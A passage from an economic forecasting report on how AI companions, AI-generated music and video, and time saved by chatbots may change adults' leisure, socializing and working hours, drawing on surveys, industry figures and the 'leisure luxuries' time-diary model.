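Forecasters who start from the same data but assume different ceilings will get different forecasts. If the ceiling is 50% of adults, the ratio of users to future users is 6 to 44, or 0.14, in mid-2025 and 15 to 35, or 0.43, at the end of 2030. The ratio roughly triples in those five and a half years. Another five years at that pace takes it to 1.21, which means 27% of adults are users. The table repeats the calculation for three other ceilings. The 25%, 50% and 72% figures come from comparisons panelists made when explaining their forecasts.

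| Assumed ceiling | Reason for it | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Rough share of US adults in therapy | 15% | 22% | 24% |
| 33% | Curve through all three panel points | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 50% | Share of US adults using Facebook daily in 2021 | 15% | 27% | 39% |
| 72% | Peak share of US adults using Facebook at all | 15% | 29% | 46% |

The rows are identical in 2030, so polls before then can't show which ceiling is right. They differ by 7 or 8 points in 2035 and by 22 in 2040. For a forecast to 2035, the starting level matters about as much as the ceiling. If only 3% of adults used AI daily for company in mid-2025, which is consistent with the surveys, the 33% curve at the same speed gives 18% at the end of 2035 instead of 24%.

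Some evidence suggests a low ceiling on how many people will use AI for company. Half of American adults don't use chatbots, and 67% of those told Pew they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, and fear of being judged for only 3%. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) describes use among Generation Z, the group most likely to adopt new technology, as plateauing. However, the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026, although Pew changed the wording of its question in between. Many people who now use a chatbot for recipes or work may later start talking to it about their day.

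The ceiling also depends on how many people quit. If a quarter of users stop each year, then 7.5% of all adults must start, or start again, each year to keep 30% of adults as daily users. That is about one in nine non-users. If a tenth of users stop each year, it is about one in 23. Making companions harder to give up would therefore raise the ceiling, even if it attracted nobody new.

### What speeds up or slows down use

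Memory is one such thing, because a companion that remembers a user's family and worries is hard to replace. In Elon's survey, 28% of companion users had already told the AI how to treat them, 19% had given it a name and 16% had customized its personality. Voice lets people use AI when they can't easily type. Some 39% had talked to AI when bored or while doing something else, such as driving or cooking. This use may take little time from other activities, and time diaries would miss it. A physical body could increase use further, as the 50 interactions a day reported by ElliQ's maker suggest, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the robot's body from the effect of who owns one.

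Price probably matters less than it did for earlier entertainment. The main chatbots have free versions, and a monthly subscription costs the same however long someone uses it. Cheaper computing will probably mainly improve the free versions, as companies give everyone the longer memory and voice features they now limit or charge for.

Habit and self-control affect use in ways that price doesn't. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) presents an economic model of both, in which each person has a stock of habit, S, and a larger stock makes them want to use their phone more now. The stock in the next period is ρ × (S + x), where x is the person's use in this period and ρ is the fraction that carries over. People in the model also use their phones more than they had planned because they give in to temptation, which they don't fully foresee.

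The economists then ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users to estimate the model. They paid one group to cut down on social media and similar apps for about three weeks. The group used these apps 56 minutes a day less while being paid and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks afterward, which suggests that the habit had weakened. The economists gave another group a tool for setting their own time limits, and that group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day. People with perfect self-control would have little reason to set a limit. The economists fitted the model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

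If the same were true of AI companions, someone who used one for 30 minutes a day would spend about 9 of those minutes against their own better judgment. The estimate may not apply to companions, since a conversation differs from a feed. But some of Elon's companion users had similar concerns. About 27% said the AI at times wants to keep them talking, and 20% had asked an AI whether they were using AI in a healthy or a dependent way. Habit also affects the timing of a forecast, because if this year's use makes people want more next year, a better product in 2027 will not have its full effect until some years later.

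Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, roughly 30 times the winning bid in its bankruptcy sale, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In January 2026 the company had settled several lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or come to other harm after using the app. The bankruptcy probably had little effect on how many people use AI for company. Only about 8% of Elon's companion users had used Character.AI in the past six months, compared with 83% for ChatGPT, so even a complete shutdown would have affected about 2% of adult internet users, many of whom had other chatbots.

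The lawsuits could have a wider effect than the bankruptcy. Axios reports that courts treated the chatbot as a product, not as protected speech, which exposes other companies to similar claims. Makers of general assistants might respond by making them less affectionate, which would affect far more users. Privacy worries could also put people off. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes one privacy dispute. In Elon's survey, taken before the bankruptcy, only 31% of companion users had a lot of or complete trust that their conversations were private.

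Public opinion is a weaker limit on the use of AI for company, because many people disapprove of things that they or their friends go on doing. In another Pew survey, which Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) summarizes, 39% of Americans thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the opposite.

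The panel's question covers only adults, so limits on minors don't affect it directly. The limits could still lower adult use later if people who grow up without AI companions are slower to form the habit. That effect would depend heavily on enforcement. Common Sense Media noted in 2025 that platforms that claimed to be for adults relied on users to state their own age, so younger people could easily get in.

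China has gone furthest in regulating AI companionship, with rules introduced in July 2026 to curb "emotional dependence" on chatbots, especially those with humanlike personas. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the rules ban minors from having relationships with AI and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental crisis. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* reported that a core motive was concern over falling birth rates and fear that people in love with chatbots will not find partners and have children. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the *Journal* that officials dislike the idea of such relationships taking people "out of the marriage market".

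Because the Chinese government is concerned that AI companions lower birth rates, a forecast for China should assume a lower maximum level of use than one for the United States, at least for products designed to act as partners. The government's concern is not evidence that AI companions do lower birth rates. The effect on general assistants is harder to predict, since a user can ask for affection from a chatbot designed for office work. Surveys that ask the same question in China before and after July 2026 would show how much a government can reduce this kind of use, but the rules apply to the whole country, so there is no unaffected region for comparison.

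## How much attention AI-made entertainment can win

People who would never want company from an AI may still spend more time on entertainment because of AI. Recommender systems, the software that decides what each user of an app sees next, can use AI to choose better among works that people made. AI can also make songs and shows so cheaply that far more of them exist, or make a work for one person, such as a story with a character who replies. Companies and researchers have measured the appeal of all three, but rarely in minutes per day, the measure needed for a forecast.

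### Better recommendations

The best figures on recommenders come from the companies that run them. Meta's *2026* (2026) reports that changes to Facebook's ranking in the last quarter of 2025 raised views of unpaid feed and video posts by 7%, and that Americans' video time on Facebook grew by a double-digit percentage over the year. Social Media Today reports that ranking changes in the same quarter raised time spent on Threads, Meta's text-based network, by 20%.

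These numbers probably overstate the effect on how people spend their time. Views can rise without an equal rise in time spent, and companies choose which results to publish. Each figure also covers a single app. If a better feed keeps someone on Threads for six more minutes, and five of those would otherwise have gone to TikTok, their screen time rises by one minute.

Recommenders have also been improving for many years, so the baseline's downward trend in socializing already includes some of their effect. A forecaster should add only the extra effect of recommenders improving faster than before.

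### Cheaper production

China's micro-dramas, serialized shows made for phone screens, are the largest test so far of what happens when AI makes entertainment cheap. Caixin Global (2026) attributes the boom in AI versions to better video models such as ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026. The better AI dramas cost about a tenth as much as live-action ones, and a team can finish a 100-episode series in three days (Xinhua, 2026). According to Xu (2026), the head of China's broadcast regulator said that nearly 550,000 micro-dramas came out in the first ten months of 2026, about 17 times as many as in all of 2025. More than 94% of them were AI dramas.

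AI dramas drew a much smaller share of plays than of titles. In the first quarter, they were over 95% of titles but drew 4% of "core plays", a measure for which Xu could find no definition. Around the Spring Festival, there were about 50 AI titles for every live-action one, yet the live-action titles drew 25 times as many plays in total, or about 1,250 times as many per title. An industry executive quoted in *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026) estimated that only 0.5% of the titles released by September became hits.

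The viewing figures come from early 2026, when Seedance 2.0 was new, and other evidence points to a larger AI audience. AI titles held 38 of the top 100 places in a January micro-drama chart, up from 7 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined*. Xinhua cites a forecast of 40 billion yuan for the AI short-drama market in 2026, and Zhang cites a projection of more than 120 billion for all micro-dramas. If the two figures are comparable, AI dramas make up at most a third of the market. Their share of the audience could therefore range from 4% to about a third.

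Even a huge hit adds little viewing time per person. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, an AI series by a six-person team, passed 4 billion views in its first 12 weeks. Each episode lasts less than two minutes, so people watched at most 8 billion minutes. That averages about 13 minutes for each of the 600 million or more people who watch AI short dramas, or less than 10 seconds a day.

More titles also bring diminishing returns. If the quality of new shows follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 shows will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. Ten times as many shows therefore improve the best one by only about 0.6 standard deviations. Viewers gain from that only if they find the show, so making more shows won't have much effect on viewing without good recommendations.

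Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI videos, shows how quickly interest can fade. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Monthly downloads then fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, and the app had earned only about $2.1 million from in-app purchases (ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*). OpenAI announced in March that it would close the app.

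People may have liked AI videos even though Sora failed. Sacra's investor research report *Why Sora failed* argues that people mostly watched them on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of users, while Sora had about 5 million. An AI clip in an Instagram feed usually replaces another clip, so AI videos could become very popular without adding much to viewing time.

### What the Deezer figures can and cannot show

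On Deezer, as the first section described, AI tracks exceed half of uploads on peak days but account for 1–3% of streams. Uploads include only new tracks, while streams cover the whole catalog, including decades of old hits, so even very popular new music would have a smaller share of streams than of uploads. A fairer comparison would count only streams of tracks released in the same months.

Uploads are also a poor guide to what listeners want, because AI tracks cost very little to make and upload. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) point out that a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams. Many uploaders don't need listeners at all. If fraud still accounts for as much as 85% of AI streams, as it did in 2025, genuine streams of AI music make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. At that rate, someone who plays an hour of music a day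 would hear 5 to 16 seconds of AI music.

The supply of AI music has grown quickly without a visible change in its share of listening. Deezer received nearly 30,000 AI tracks a day in August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025) and almost 75,000 a day by April 2026 (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). By October, it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day. Deezer put AI's share of streams at 1–3% in both April and October, though the share could have tripled within that range.

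The figures don't measure how much people would listen to AI tracks if Deezer treated them like any others. Deezer doesn't recommend the tracks, so listeners mostly have to search for them or follow a link. It also removed them from its editors' playlists, partly to see how many people played them unprompted. The 1–3% is therefore closer to a measure of deliberate demand than of what people would accept in a playlist.

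Other evidence suggests that people hear more AI music elsewhere, often without knowing it. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Deezer (2026)). In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for the same report, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But one track among hundreds may mean very little listening.

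Surveys give much higher estimates. A Morgan Stanley survey found that 60% of Americans aged 18 to 29 listen to AI music, for an average of three hours a week, according to MusicRadar's *The kids are alright?*. That would be about 15 minutes a day across the whole age group, compared with seconds on Deezer. People can't accurately report how much AI music they hear when they can't recognize it, so the survey figure may be far off in either direction. A streaming service could better measure how much attention AI music can win by recommending AI tracks to a random group of users and comparing their total listening time with everyone else's.

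A forecast depends on total listening time, because AI tracks could take half of all streams without changing how much music people play. People also often play music while doing something else, and a time diary would record that other activity as the main one.

### Why passing a blind test doesn't add minutes

AI-made works now do well when people don't know who made them. In a 2025 test for Deezer, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from one human song. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners also did no better than guessing when researchers paired songs at random, but they could pick out the AI song when the two were very similar. In one 2024 experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues, listeners said they were more likely to replay AI songs than human ones.

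Fiction shows a similar pattern. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of creative writing programs and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the models worked from instructions alone, 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while 516 general readers slightly preferred the AI's. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After that, experts judged the AI passage better written 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. The models were from 2024, so current ones might do better.

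However, these tests measure which of two works people prefer once they are already reading or listening. A forecaster needs to know whether people would read or listen for longer, and what that extra time would replace. A preference for one passage over another after perhaps two minutes of reading is weak evidence that someone would finish an AI novel, and weaker evidence that they would read it instead of spending an evening with friends.

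Knowing that AI made something also changes what people do with it. In a University of Dayton study, 88% of people said they preferred human-made music, but after 60 seconds of listening they rated the same song equally highly whether its label said human or AI (University of Dayton, *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play*, 2026). They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse the AI music and, according to the published paper, *Liking Without Endorsing*, less willing to replay or share it. In an experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues, listeners were less willing to replay or pay for a song when they learned that AI had made it, though this was mainly true of pop listeners.

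The effect of labels varies by medium and is still uncertain. *Liking Without Endorsing* found that the penalty for AI authorship persisted for writing. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories labeled as AI-written scored 4.52 on average and those labeled as human-written scored 4.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 250 readers in three groups, the experiment would probably have missed a penalty smaller than about 0.4 points.

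Much entertainment is social. People watch a series partly to talk about it, and follow singers partly for their fame or interesting lives. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 60% of streaming users said fully AI-generated tracks should not appear in the main charts alongside human music. Attitudes could still soften, and AI works can build a following. Millions of viewers ordered future seasons of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* before their release.

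### Works made for one person

A character that talks to one user, or a game that invents new scenes as someone plays, has no human-made equivalent to switch to. Neither has a last episode, which would be a natural point to stop. This may be why people spend the most time on AI entertainment apps of this kind. Sensor Tower estimated that Character.AI users spent 93 minutes a day on the app in 2024.

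Few people have such habits so far. Even if all of the 3% of American adults who use Character.AI spent 93 minutes a day on it, the average across all adults would be less than 3 minutes. That is still far more than the few seconds of AI music on Deezer, so the number of heavy users of interactive characters is more useful for forecasting than the number of AI songs or shows.

Personalized stories are becoming cheap to make. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81 per author to train a model and generate enough text for a novel, not counting the human work of turning that text into a finished book. A reader could use the same method to order endless stories in the style of a favorite writer. But these stories would lack the appeal of a book that friends are discussing, because nobody else would have read them. The experiment doesn't show how much readers would mind this, because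 the researchers chose the passages rather than letting readers request their own stories.

### What people do with time that AI saves

AI can also increase leisure by shortening chores, even if it doesn't improve entertainment. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked web browsing on American home computers from 2021 to 2024. They compared the browsing of 42,886 households in 2022, before ChatGPT had spread, with the same households' browsing in 2024. Because people who adopt ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, the economists used each household's 2021 browsing to predict whether it would adopt ChatGPT. Households that had spent more time on sites ChatGPT could replace, such as Wikipedia and study aids, were more likely to adopt it.

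By this method, adopting ChatGPT multiplied time on leisure sites by about 4.5, while time on productive sites such as search engines and job boards stayed the same. Gaming's share of browsing rose by about 10 percentage points. People probably weren't using ChatGPT for entertainment, since about 80% of browsing in the half hours when they used it was on productive sites. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT roughly doubled how much people got done in the same productive time.

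The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 11% more leisure browsing to about 18 times as much. The method also magnifies small errors. Households with one standard deviation more exposure to ChatGPT were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt it, and their leisure browsing rose by about 4%. The calculation attributes that whole 4% to the extra 2.5% of households. If exposed households had increased their leisure browsing by 1% for some other reason, the estimate would be too high by nearly 50%. The two groups' browsing followed similar paths in the year before ChatGPT came out, which makes such a difference less likely.

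It is also unclear where the extra leisure time came from. Total browsing more than tripled and productive browsing did not fall, so the time must have come from activities the data don't cover, such as phone use, television, sleep or time with other people. If people only moved their scrolling from a phone to a laptop, their total leisure did not change. An article from Stanford (2026) describes users spending their free time on Instagram, Netflix or relaxing with friends, but the browsing data cannot show time with friends.

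Workers seem to take some of the time AI saves them as breaks. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and found that AI reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job and did not produce more. Official statistics on working hours may miss this change because they are still at work. But Blank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiang and others, which found that people in jobs more exposed to AI work longer hours and have less leisure. A forecast should therefore include the possibility that AI adds no free time.

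## Leisure luxuries: measuring how much better leisure has become

Economists can use time diaries to estimate how much more people enjoy an hour of leisure than they used to, and whether that makes them work less. Blind tests and company reports don't show either. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* and applied it to video games and computers. A forecaster could use the same method for AI, although the diaries collected so far are poorly suited to it.

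### The puzzle of young men's hours

In 2004–2007, American men aged 21 to 30 did 38.4 hours of paid work a week, according to the American Time Use Survey. By 2014–2017 they did 36.6 hours, about 4.5% less, while the hours of men aged 31 to 55 fell by 1.5%. The fall for younger men has a wide margin of error, but the larger Current Population Survey shows a similar gap between the two age groups. In that survey, annual hours of work fell by 10.9% for the younger men and 7.5% for the older men between 2000 and 2017.

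Younger men's leisure rose by 2.3 hours a week between the two diary periods. Their recreational computing, which includes games, social media, browsing and online chat, rose by 2.7 hours, so the rest of their leisure shrank slightly.

Employers may have wanted to hire or keep fewer young men, who then spent their extra free time on games. Or games may have become so good that some young men chose to work less to play more. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to know how much gaming would have grown just because young men had more free time.

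### The model

In the model, people divide their leisure among activities such as computing, television, socializing and sleep. Their total enjoyment of leisure is v:

v = Σ_i (θ_i ξ_i h_i)^(1 − 1/η_i) / (1 − 1/η_i)

Σ_i means a sum over all activities, with i labeling each one. The hours a person spends on an activity are h_i. The activity's quality, which the economists call its technology, is θ_i. It is the same for everyone and can change over time. A person's own taste for the activity is ξ_i, which varies between people but has a stable average. η_i describes how slowly the activity becomes tiresome, so if η_i is low, the tenth hour is worth much less than the first.

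People who divide their time well get the same value from the last hour of every activity. If another hour of games were worth more to them than the last hour of television, they would switch. With ω̂ as the value of that last hour, the rule gives the time spent on each activity:

h_i = (θ_i ξ_i)^(η_i − 1) × ω̂^(−η_i)

When time is scarce, ω̂ is high and people cut back on every activity, most of all those with a high η_i. When an activity gets better, people spend more hours on it if η_i is above 1 and fewer if η_i is below 1, as when a better mattress leaves someone rested sooner.

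The leisure Engel curve relates a person's total leisure, H, to the time they give to one activity. Its slope, β_i, is the percentage by which that time rises when total leisure rises by 1%:

β_i = η_i / η̄

Here η̄ is the average of the η_i, weighted by each activity's share of leisure, s_i. An activity with β_i above 1 is a leisure luxury, which takes up a larger share of any extra free time than of existing leisure.

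To find the change in quality, the economists compare computing, labeled I, with eating, sleeping and personal care, labeled ESP. They count only ESP time beyond seven hours a day as leisure and assume that its quality has not changed:

(η_I − 1) Δln θ_I = Δln h_I − (β_I / β_ESP) Δln h_ESP

Δln is the change in a quantity's logarithm, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. The last term is the growth in computing that the Engel curve predicts from the growth in sleep and personal care. Any growth beyond this prediction counts as better technology. Total leisure would be a worse basis for the prediction because it includes computing, so it rises when games improve.

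Better technology makes an hour of leisure worth more compared with an hour's pay. The economists call this value ω and the number of hours worked N:

Δln ω = (s_I / ε) × (η_I − 1) Δln θ_I

Δln N = −0.86 × Δln ω

The symbol ε is the percentage by which people reduce their leisure when the value of an hour rises by 1%. The paper's main assumption is that ε equals η̄, and the formula for ω holds in that case. The 0.86, which comes from earlier research on wages, is the percentage by which hours of work change when pay changes by 1%, if an extra dollar matters as much to the worker as before.

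### An example with round numbers

Suppose a group of young men works 40 hours a week and has 60 hours of leisure, 6 of them at the computer. Let β be 2.5 for computing and 0.75 for sleep and personal care, and let η̄ and ε both be 1.2. Over several years, their leisure rises by 2.4 hours a week.

Their sleep and personal care time rises by 1.5%, which on that activity's curve implies a 2% rise in leisure, since 0.75 × 2% = 1.5%. On the computing curve, a 2% rise in leisure predicts 5% more computing, or about 0.3 hours. Computing time in the diaries rose by 25%, or 1.5 hours, so the curve leaves 20 percentage points, or 1.2 hours, unexplained.

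Computing has an η of 2.5 × 1.2 = 3, so its quality has risen by 20% ÷ (3 − 1) = 10%. An hour at the computer is now as good as 66 minutes used to be. Because computing is a tenth of leisure, ω rises by 0.10 ÷ 1.2 × 20%, or about 1.7%. The men choose their hours of work as if their pay had fallen by 1.7%. If hours fall by 0.9% for each 1% cut in pay, they work 1.5% less, or 36 minutes a week. The rest of their 2.4 hours of extra leisure must have other sources, such as a weak job market or less housework.

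### What the diaries showed

Aguiar and colleagues used diaries from 2004 to 2017 and left out full-time students under 25, so that rising college attendance would not distort the results. Because one day's diary is a poor measure of how a person usually spends time, they averaged the diaries of similar men, grouping them by education, industry, region and period. This gave 281 groups from 6,780 men aged 21 to 30.

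They estimated the curves by comparing groups with different amounts of leisure. Much of the difference came from the job market, since the recession that began in December 2007 hit some states and industries much harder than others. A layoff gives someone more free time but presumably doesn't change how much they like games compared with television. If so, differences in how these groups spend their leisure trace out the curves.

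| Activity, men aged 21 to 30 | Hours a week, 2004–2007 | Hours a week, 2014–2017 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational computing | 3.3 | 6.1 | 2.48 |
| Television and movies, including streaming | 17.4 | 15.8 | 1.19 |
| Socializing | 7.8 | 7.6 | 0.46 |
| Eating, sleeping and personal care | 24.3 | 26.0 | 0.76 |
| Other leisure | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.97 |

For young men, computing was by far the strongest luxury. Its β was 1.81 for women aged 21 to 30 and about 1.4 for older men and women. The gap between young men and young women could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that computing affects young men differently. The socializing category includes parties, dating and religious activities, so it is broader than the in-person socializing measured elsewhere.

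Sleep and personal care rose by 6.7%, so the curves predicted a 22.1% rise in computing. Computing actually rose by 60.4%, which leaves 38.3% attributed to better technology. These percentages are changes in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, computing rose by 85%, from 3.3 to 6.1 hours. The curves account for about 0.8 hours of that increase and better technology for about 2.

With computing at 7.8% of leisure and ε at 1.19, the estimated value of young men's time rose by 2.5%, which is estimated to have lowered their hours of work by 2.2%. That is nearly half of their 4.5% decline in hours and nearly three quarters of the difference between their decline and older men's. Sampling error alone gives the 2.2% estimate a range of about 0.4% to 4%. The estimated fall in hours was 0.8% for younger women and close to zero for older men and women.

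A 2.2% fall in working hours is about 50 minutes a week. Dividing that by the 2 extra hours of computing due to better technology gives a displacement ratio for paid work of about 0.4. The ratio comes from a model, since nobody observed men giving up work to play games, but it is in the form the chain of estimates needs.

In an early working-paper version, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) estimated a fall in hours of 1.5 to 3.0%, or 38 to 79% of the gap with older men. A revision by Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2018) explains that the low end assumes young men live on what they earn. Working less then means buying less, so better games reduce their work only about half as much as in the high-end case. The high end assumes that an extra dollar matters no more to them when they work less, for instance because their parents help out. In 2015, 67% of young men without jobs lived with a parent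 or close relative, up from 46% in 2000. The published estimate of 2.2% uses only the high-end assumption, so it is probably too high for people who pay their own rent.

### Testing the assumptions

Free time alone could explain the rise in computing only if the Engel curve were much steeper than estimated. With the same growth in sleep and personal care, β for computing would have to be about 6.9 instead of 2.48. This is a strong reason to believe that computing became more attractive to young men. Allowing the curve to bend changes the unexplained growth only from 38.3% to 38.0%, according to the *Online Appendix for “Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men”*.

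The comparison across groups could still be biased. If the groups with the most leisure also liked computers most, the estimated curve would be too steep and the method would understate the gain in quality. When the economists adjusted for lasting differences between industries, β fell to 1.53 and the rise in the value of time grew from 2.5% to 3.1%. The opposite pattern would make the method overstate the gain, but none of their adjustments gave evidence of it.

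Sleep may be a poor yardstick, because recorded sleep rose for every group in the survey, perhaps partly because of how coders classified it. Using all other leisure as the yardstick instead raises the estimated fall in young men's hours from 2.2% to 3.4%.

The assumption that tastes are stable is the hardest to defend. In the model, a drop in the stigma of gaming has the same effect as an improvement in games. In *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, Kimbrough (2019) argues that it became more acceptable for men without jobs to keep playing into their twenties. Men who lived with their parents increased their gaming from about two hours a week in 2004–2006 to over six in 2015–2017, while those who lived elsewhere stayed below three. Men born after 1985 played about as much at 23 as men born a few years earlier had at 21, but the difference between the two groups had shrunk by age 25. Kimbrough reasons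 that better technology should have drawn in all young men in similar ways.

This evidence weakens the case that better technology caused the increase in gaming, but doesn't rule it out. In the data of Aguiar and colleagues, employed young men also increased their gaming, from 1.9 to 3.2 hours a week, which a change in norms among men without jobs would not explain. Whether the cause was better games or less stigma, leisure became more enjoyable and the pull away from work is the same. The cause matters more for a forecast, because technology can keep improving after the stigma is gone.

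A change in the stigma of being out of work would be a bigger problem. If living at home without a job became more acceptable, some young men would work less and then play more games. The method would correctly attribute the gaming that the curve predicts to their extra free time. But if they played more than that, it would wrongly treat the excess as a reason they left work.

Job loss raises a similar worry, so the economists applied the method to the worst of the recession. Young men's working hours fell by about 10% between 2007–2008 and 2009–2010. By this method, better computing explains only about a tenth of that fall, so the method doesn't attribute every drop in hours to games. But it can't detect slower effects, because each person fills in only one diary. A man who loses his job may become good at a game, make friends in it, and then want a job less. Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge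 that such habits could make the effects of a recession last longer.

The model also assumes that no two kinds of leisure are close substitutes. Kimbrough found that a fall in television watching offset the rise in gaming. If games mostly replace television, better games add less to the value of leisure than the model implies. Aguiar and colleagues tested the assumption using big televised sports events, which added 10.8 minutes of television a day and did not measurably reduce computing time. But that result comes from people of all ages, most of whom rarely play games, and the figures for young men alone were too imprecise to be useful.

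Converting quality into hours of work adds more uncertainty. By varying ε and η̄ over a plausible range, the economists estimated that hours fell by between 1.5% and 5.2%. With the same 2 hours of computing, the displacement ratio for paid work would range from 0.3 to 1.

Recreation prices offer a way to check the idea without Engel curves. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) compared 42 countries and found that where inflation-adjusted recreation prices fell one percentage point a year faster, hours of work per person fell about 0.25 percentage points a year faster. This supports a link between better or cheaper leisure and less work, though other differences between countries could contribute. The comparison doesn't test whether the link appears in young men's own work histories.

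### Applying the method to AI

Unlike a rollout study, this method works for a technology that reaches everyone at about the same time. The forecaster would estimate Engel curves, compare time use in two periods, and attribute the growth that the curves don't explain to better quality.

Time with AI companions can't be the activity studied, because it was close to zero before 2022 and its percentage growth since then isn't meaningful. The forecaster could instead study all games and leisure computer use and treat AI as an improvement in that category, since survey coders would probably put chats with an AI there. AI-made shows would need a separate calculation for television.

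The baseline should include the 38% unexplained growth in computing over the decade before chatbots. Suppose the diaries show unexplained growth of 60% between 2024–2027 and 2034–2037, and computing is a tenth of young men's leisure. If the old rate would have continued, AI accounts for at most 22 of the 60 points. AI would then reduce their hours of work by at most 0.86 × (0.10 ÷ 1.19) × 22%, or 1.6%. Without subtracting the earlier growth, the estimate would be 4.3%.

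Diaries that miss phone use make this calculation underestimate the effect on work. If they miss half of all computing time in both periods, the growth rate is still right, but computing's share of leisure and the estimated effect on work are both half what they should be. If they miss a larger fraction in the later period, for instance because people talk to AI while cooking, the growth rate will be too low as well.

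AI also makes the curves harder to estimate. Aguiar and colleagues relied on differences in leisure that were unrelated to people's taste for computers. If AI replaces office workers, the people with the most new free time will also be those who already know AI best. They may use AI more at home out of habit. The estimated curve would then be too steep, and the estimated improvement in AI leisure too small. Layoffs in industries that AI has barely touched would be a better source of variation in leisure.

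The forecaster would need a separate diary code for time with AI, a record of phone use alongside the main activity, and a much larger sample. The original study had about 480 young men's diaries a year. The survey had about 14,000 respondents a year in that period, according to Kimbrough, compared with about 6,100 in 2025. At the current size, it would take roughly 30 years to collect as many young men's diaries as the original study used. The AI questions planned for 2027 won't solve this because they don't cover how long people use AI.

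Payments could provide a faster measure of quality. If someone plays a game for 100 hours a year and values an hour of their time at $15, that time is worth $1,500, so a 10% better game is worth about $150 more to them. Aguiar and colleagues applied this reasoning to spending and price data and estimated that the quality of computers and games rose by 3.6% a year. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market in which fully AI-made games outperformed games by amateurs and professionals. Telling consumers that a person had made a game did not raise what they would pay. Such an experiment could show a jump in quality years before the diaries do. But the AI games competed with other games made for the experiment, while people at home can choose among the best games ever released.

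Converting time into quality needs particular care. Blank and colleagues adapted the same model to infer how much ChatGPT speeds up online tasks at home. The same browsing data give a gain of anywhere from about 1% to 176%, depending on the assumed η̄ and on how much ChatGPT also improves leisure. A forecaster who only wants the effect on hours of work can avoid part of this problem by using unexplained growth directly, without separating out the gain in quality.

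### Where freed time goes

Automation could cut hours of work even if leisure did not improve. People would then move along their Engel curves, and time spent on leisure luxuries would grow by the largest percentage. Based on the 2014–2017 figures, a young man with an extra hour of leisure spends about 14 minutes of it on computing, 18 on television, 19 on sleep and personal care, 7 on other leisure and 3 on socializing. Computing makes up about a tenth of his total leisure but nearly a quarter of any added leisure.

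If automation cut young men's work by five hours a week and all of that time became leisure, their computing would rise by about 70 minutes and their socializing by about 17. If they instead divided the extra time in the same proportions as their existing leisure, computing would rise by 29 minutes and socializing by 36. Shorter working weeks therefore may not do much for people's social lives, even if AI companions never improve.

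The share going to computing would also grow over time. If computing became a quarter of young men's leisure and the η values stayed the same, its β would fall from about 2.5 to 1.9. But almost half of each extra hour of leisure would then go to computing, because β would multiply a much larger share.

Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern on home computers, using rain as a source of extra time online. When total browsing rose by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. These figures describe how people divide their time online, so they aren't comparable with the 2.48 for young men. Rain also keeps people indoors, which may make screens look like more of a luxury than they are when people have free time in good weather.

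A forecaster should not count this extra computing as a reason for the fall in work, because automation caused both. Some freed time will also be spent at work, since the Korean workers whom Suh and Oh surveyed took most of theirs as leisure on the job. Someone who finishes early and has to stay at their desk can't visit a friend, but they can chat with an AI on their phone. The share of this time that goes to screens could be much higher than the curves for young men suggest.

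## Whether better entertainment has reduced work

The estimate that better games and computers cut young men's working hours by 2.2% comes from a model. Comparing places that got a technology at different times is a more direct test, and economists have done this for American television.

### Television and earlier retirement

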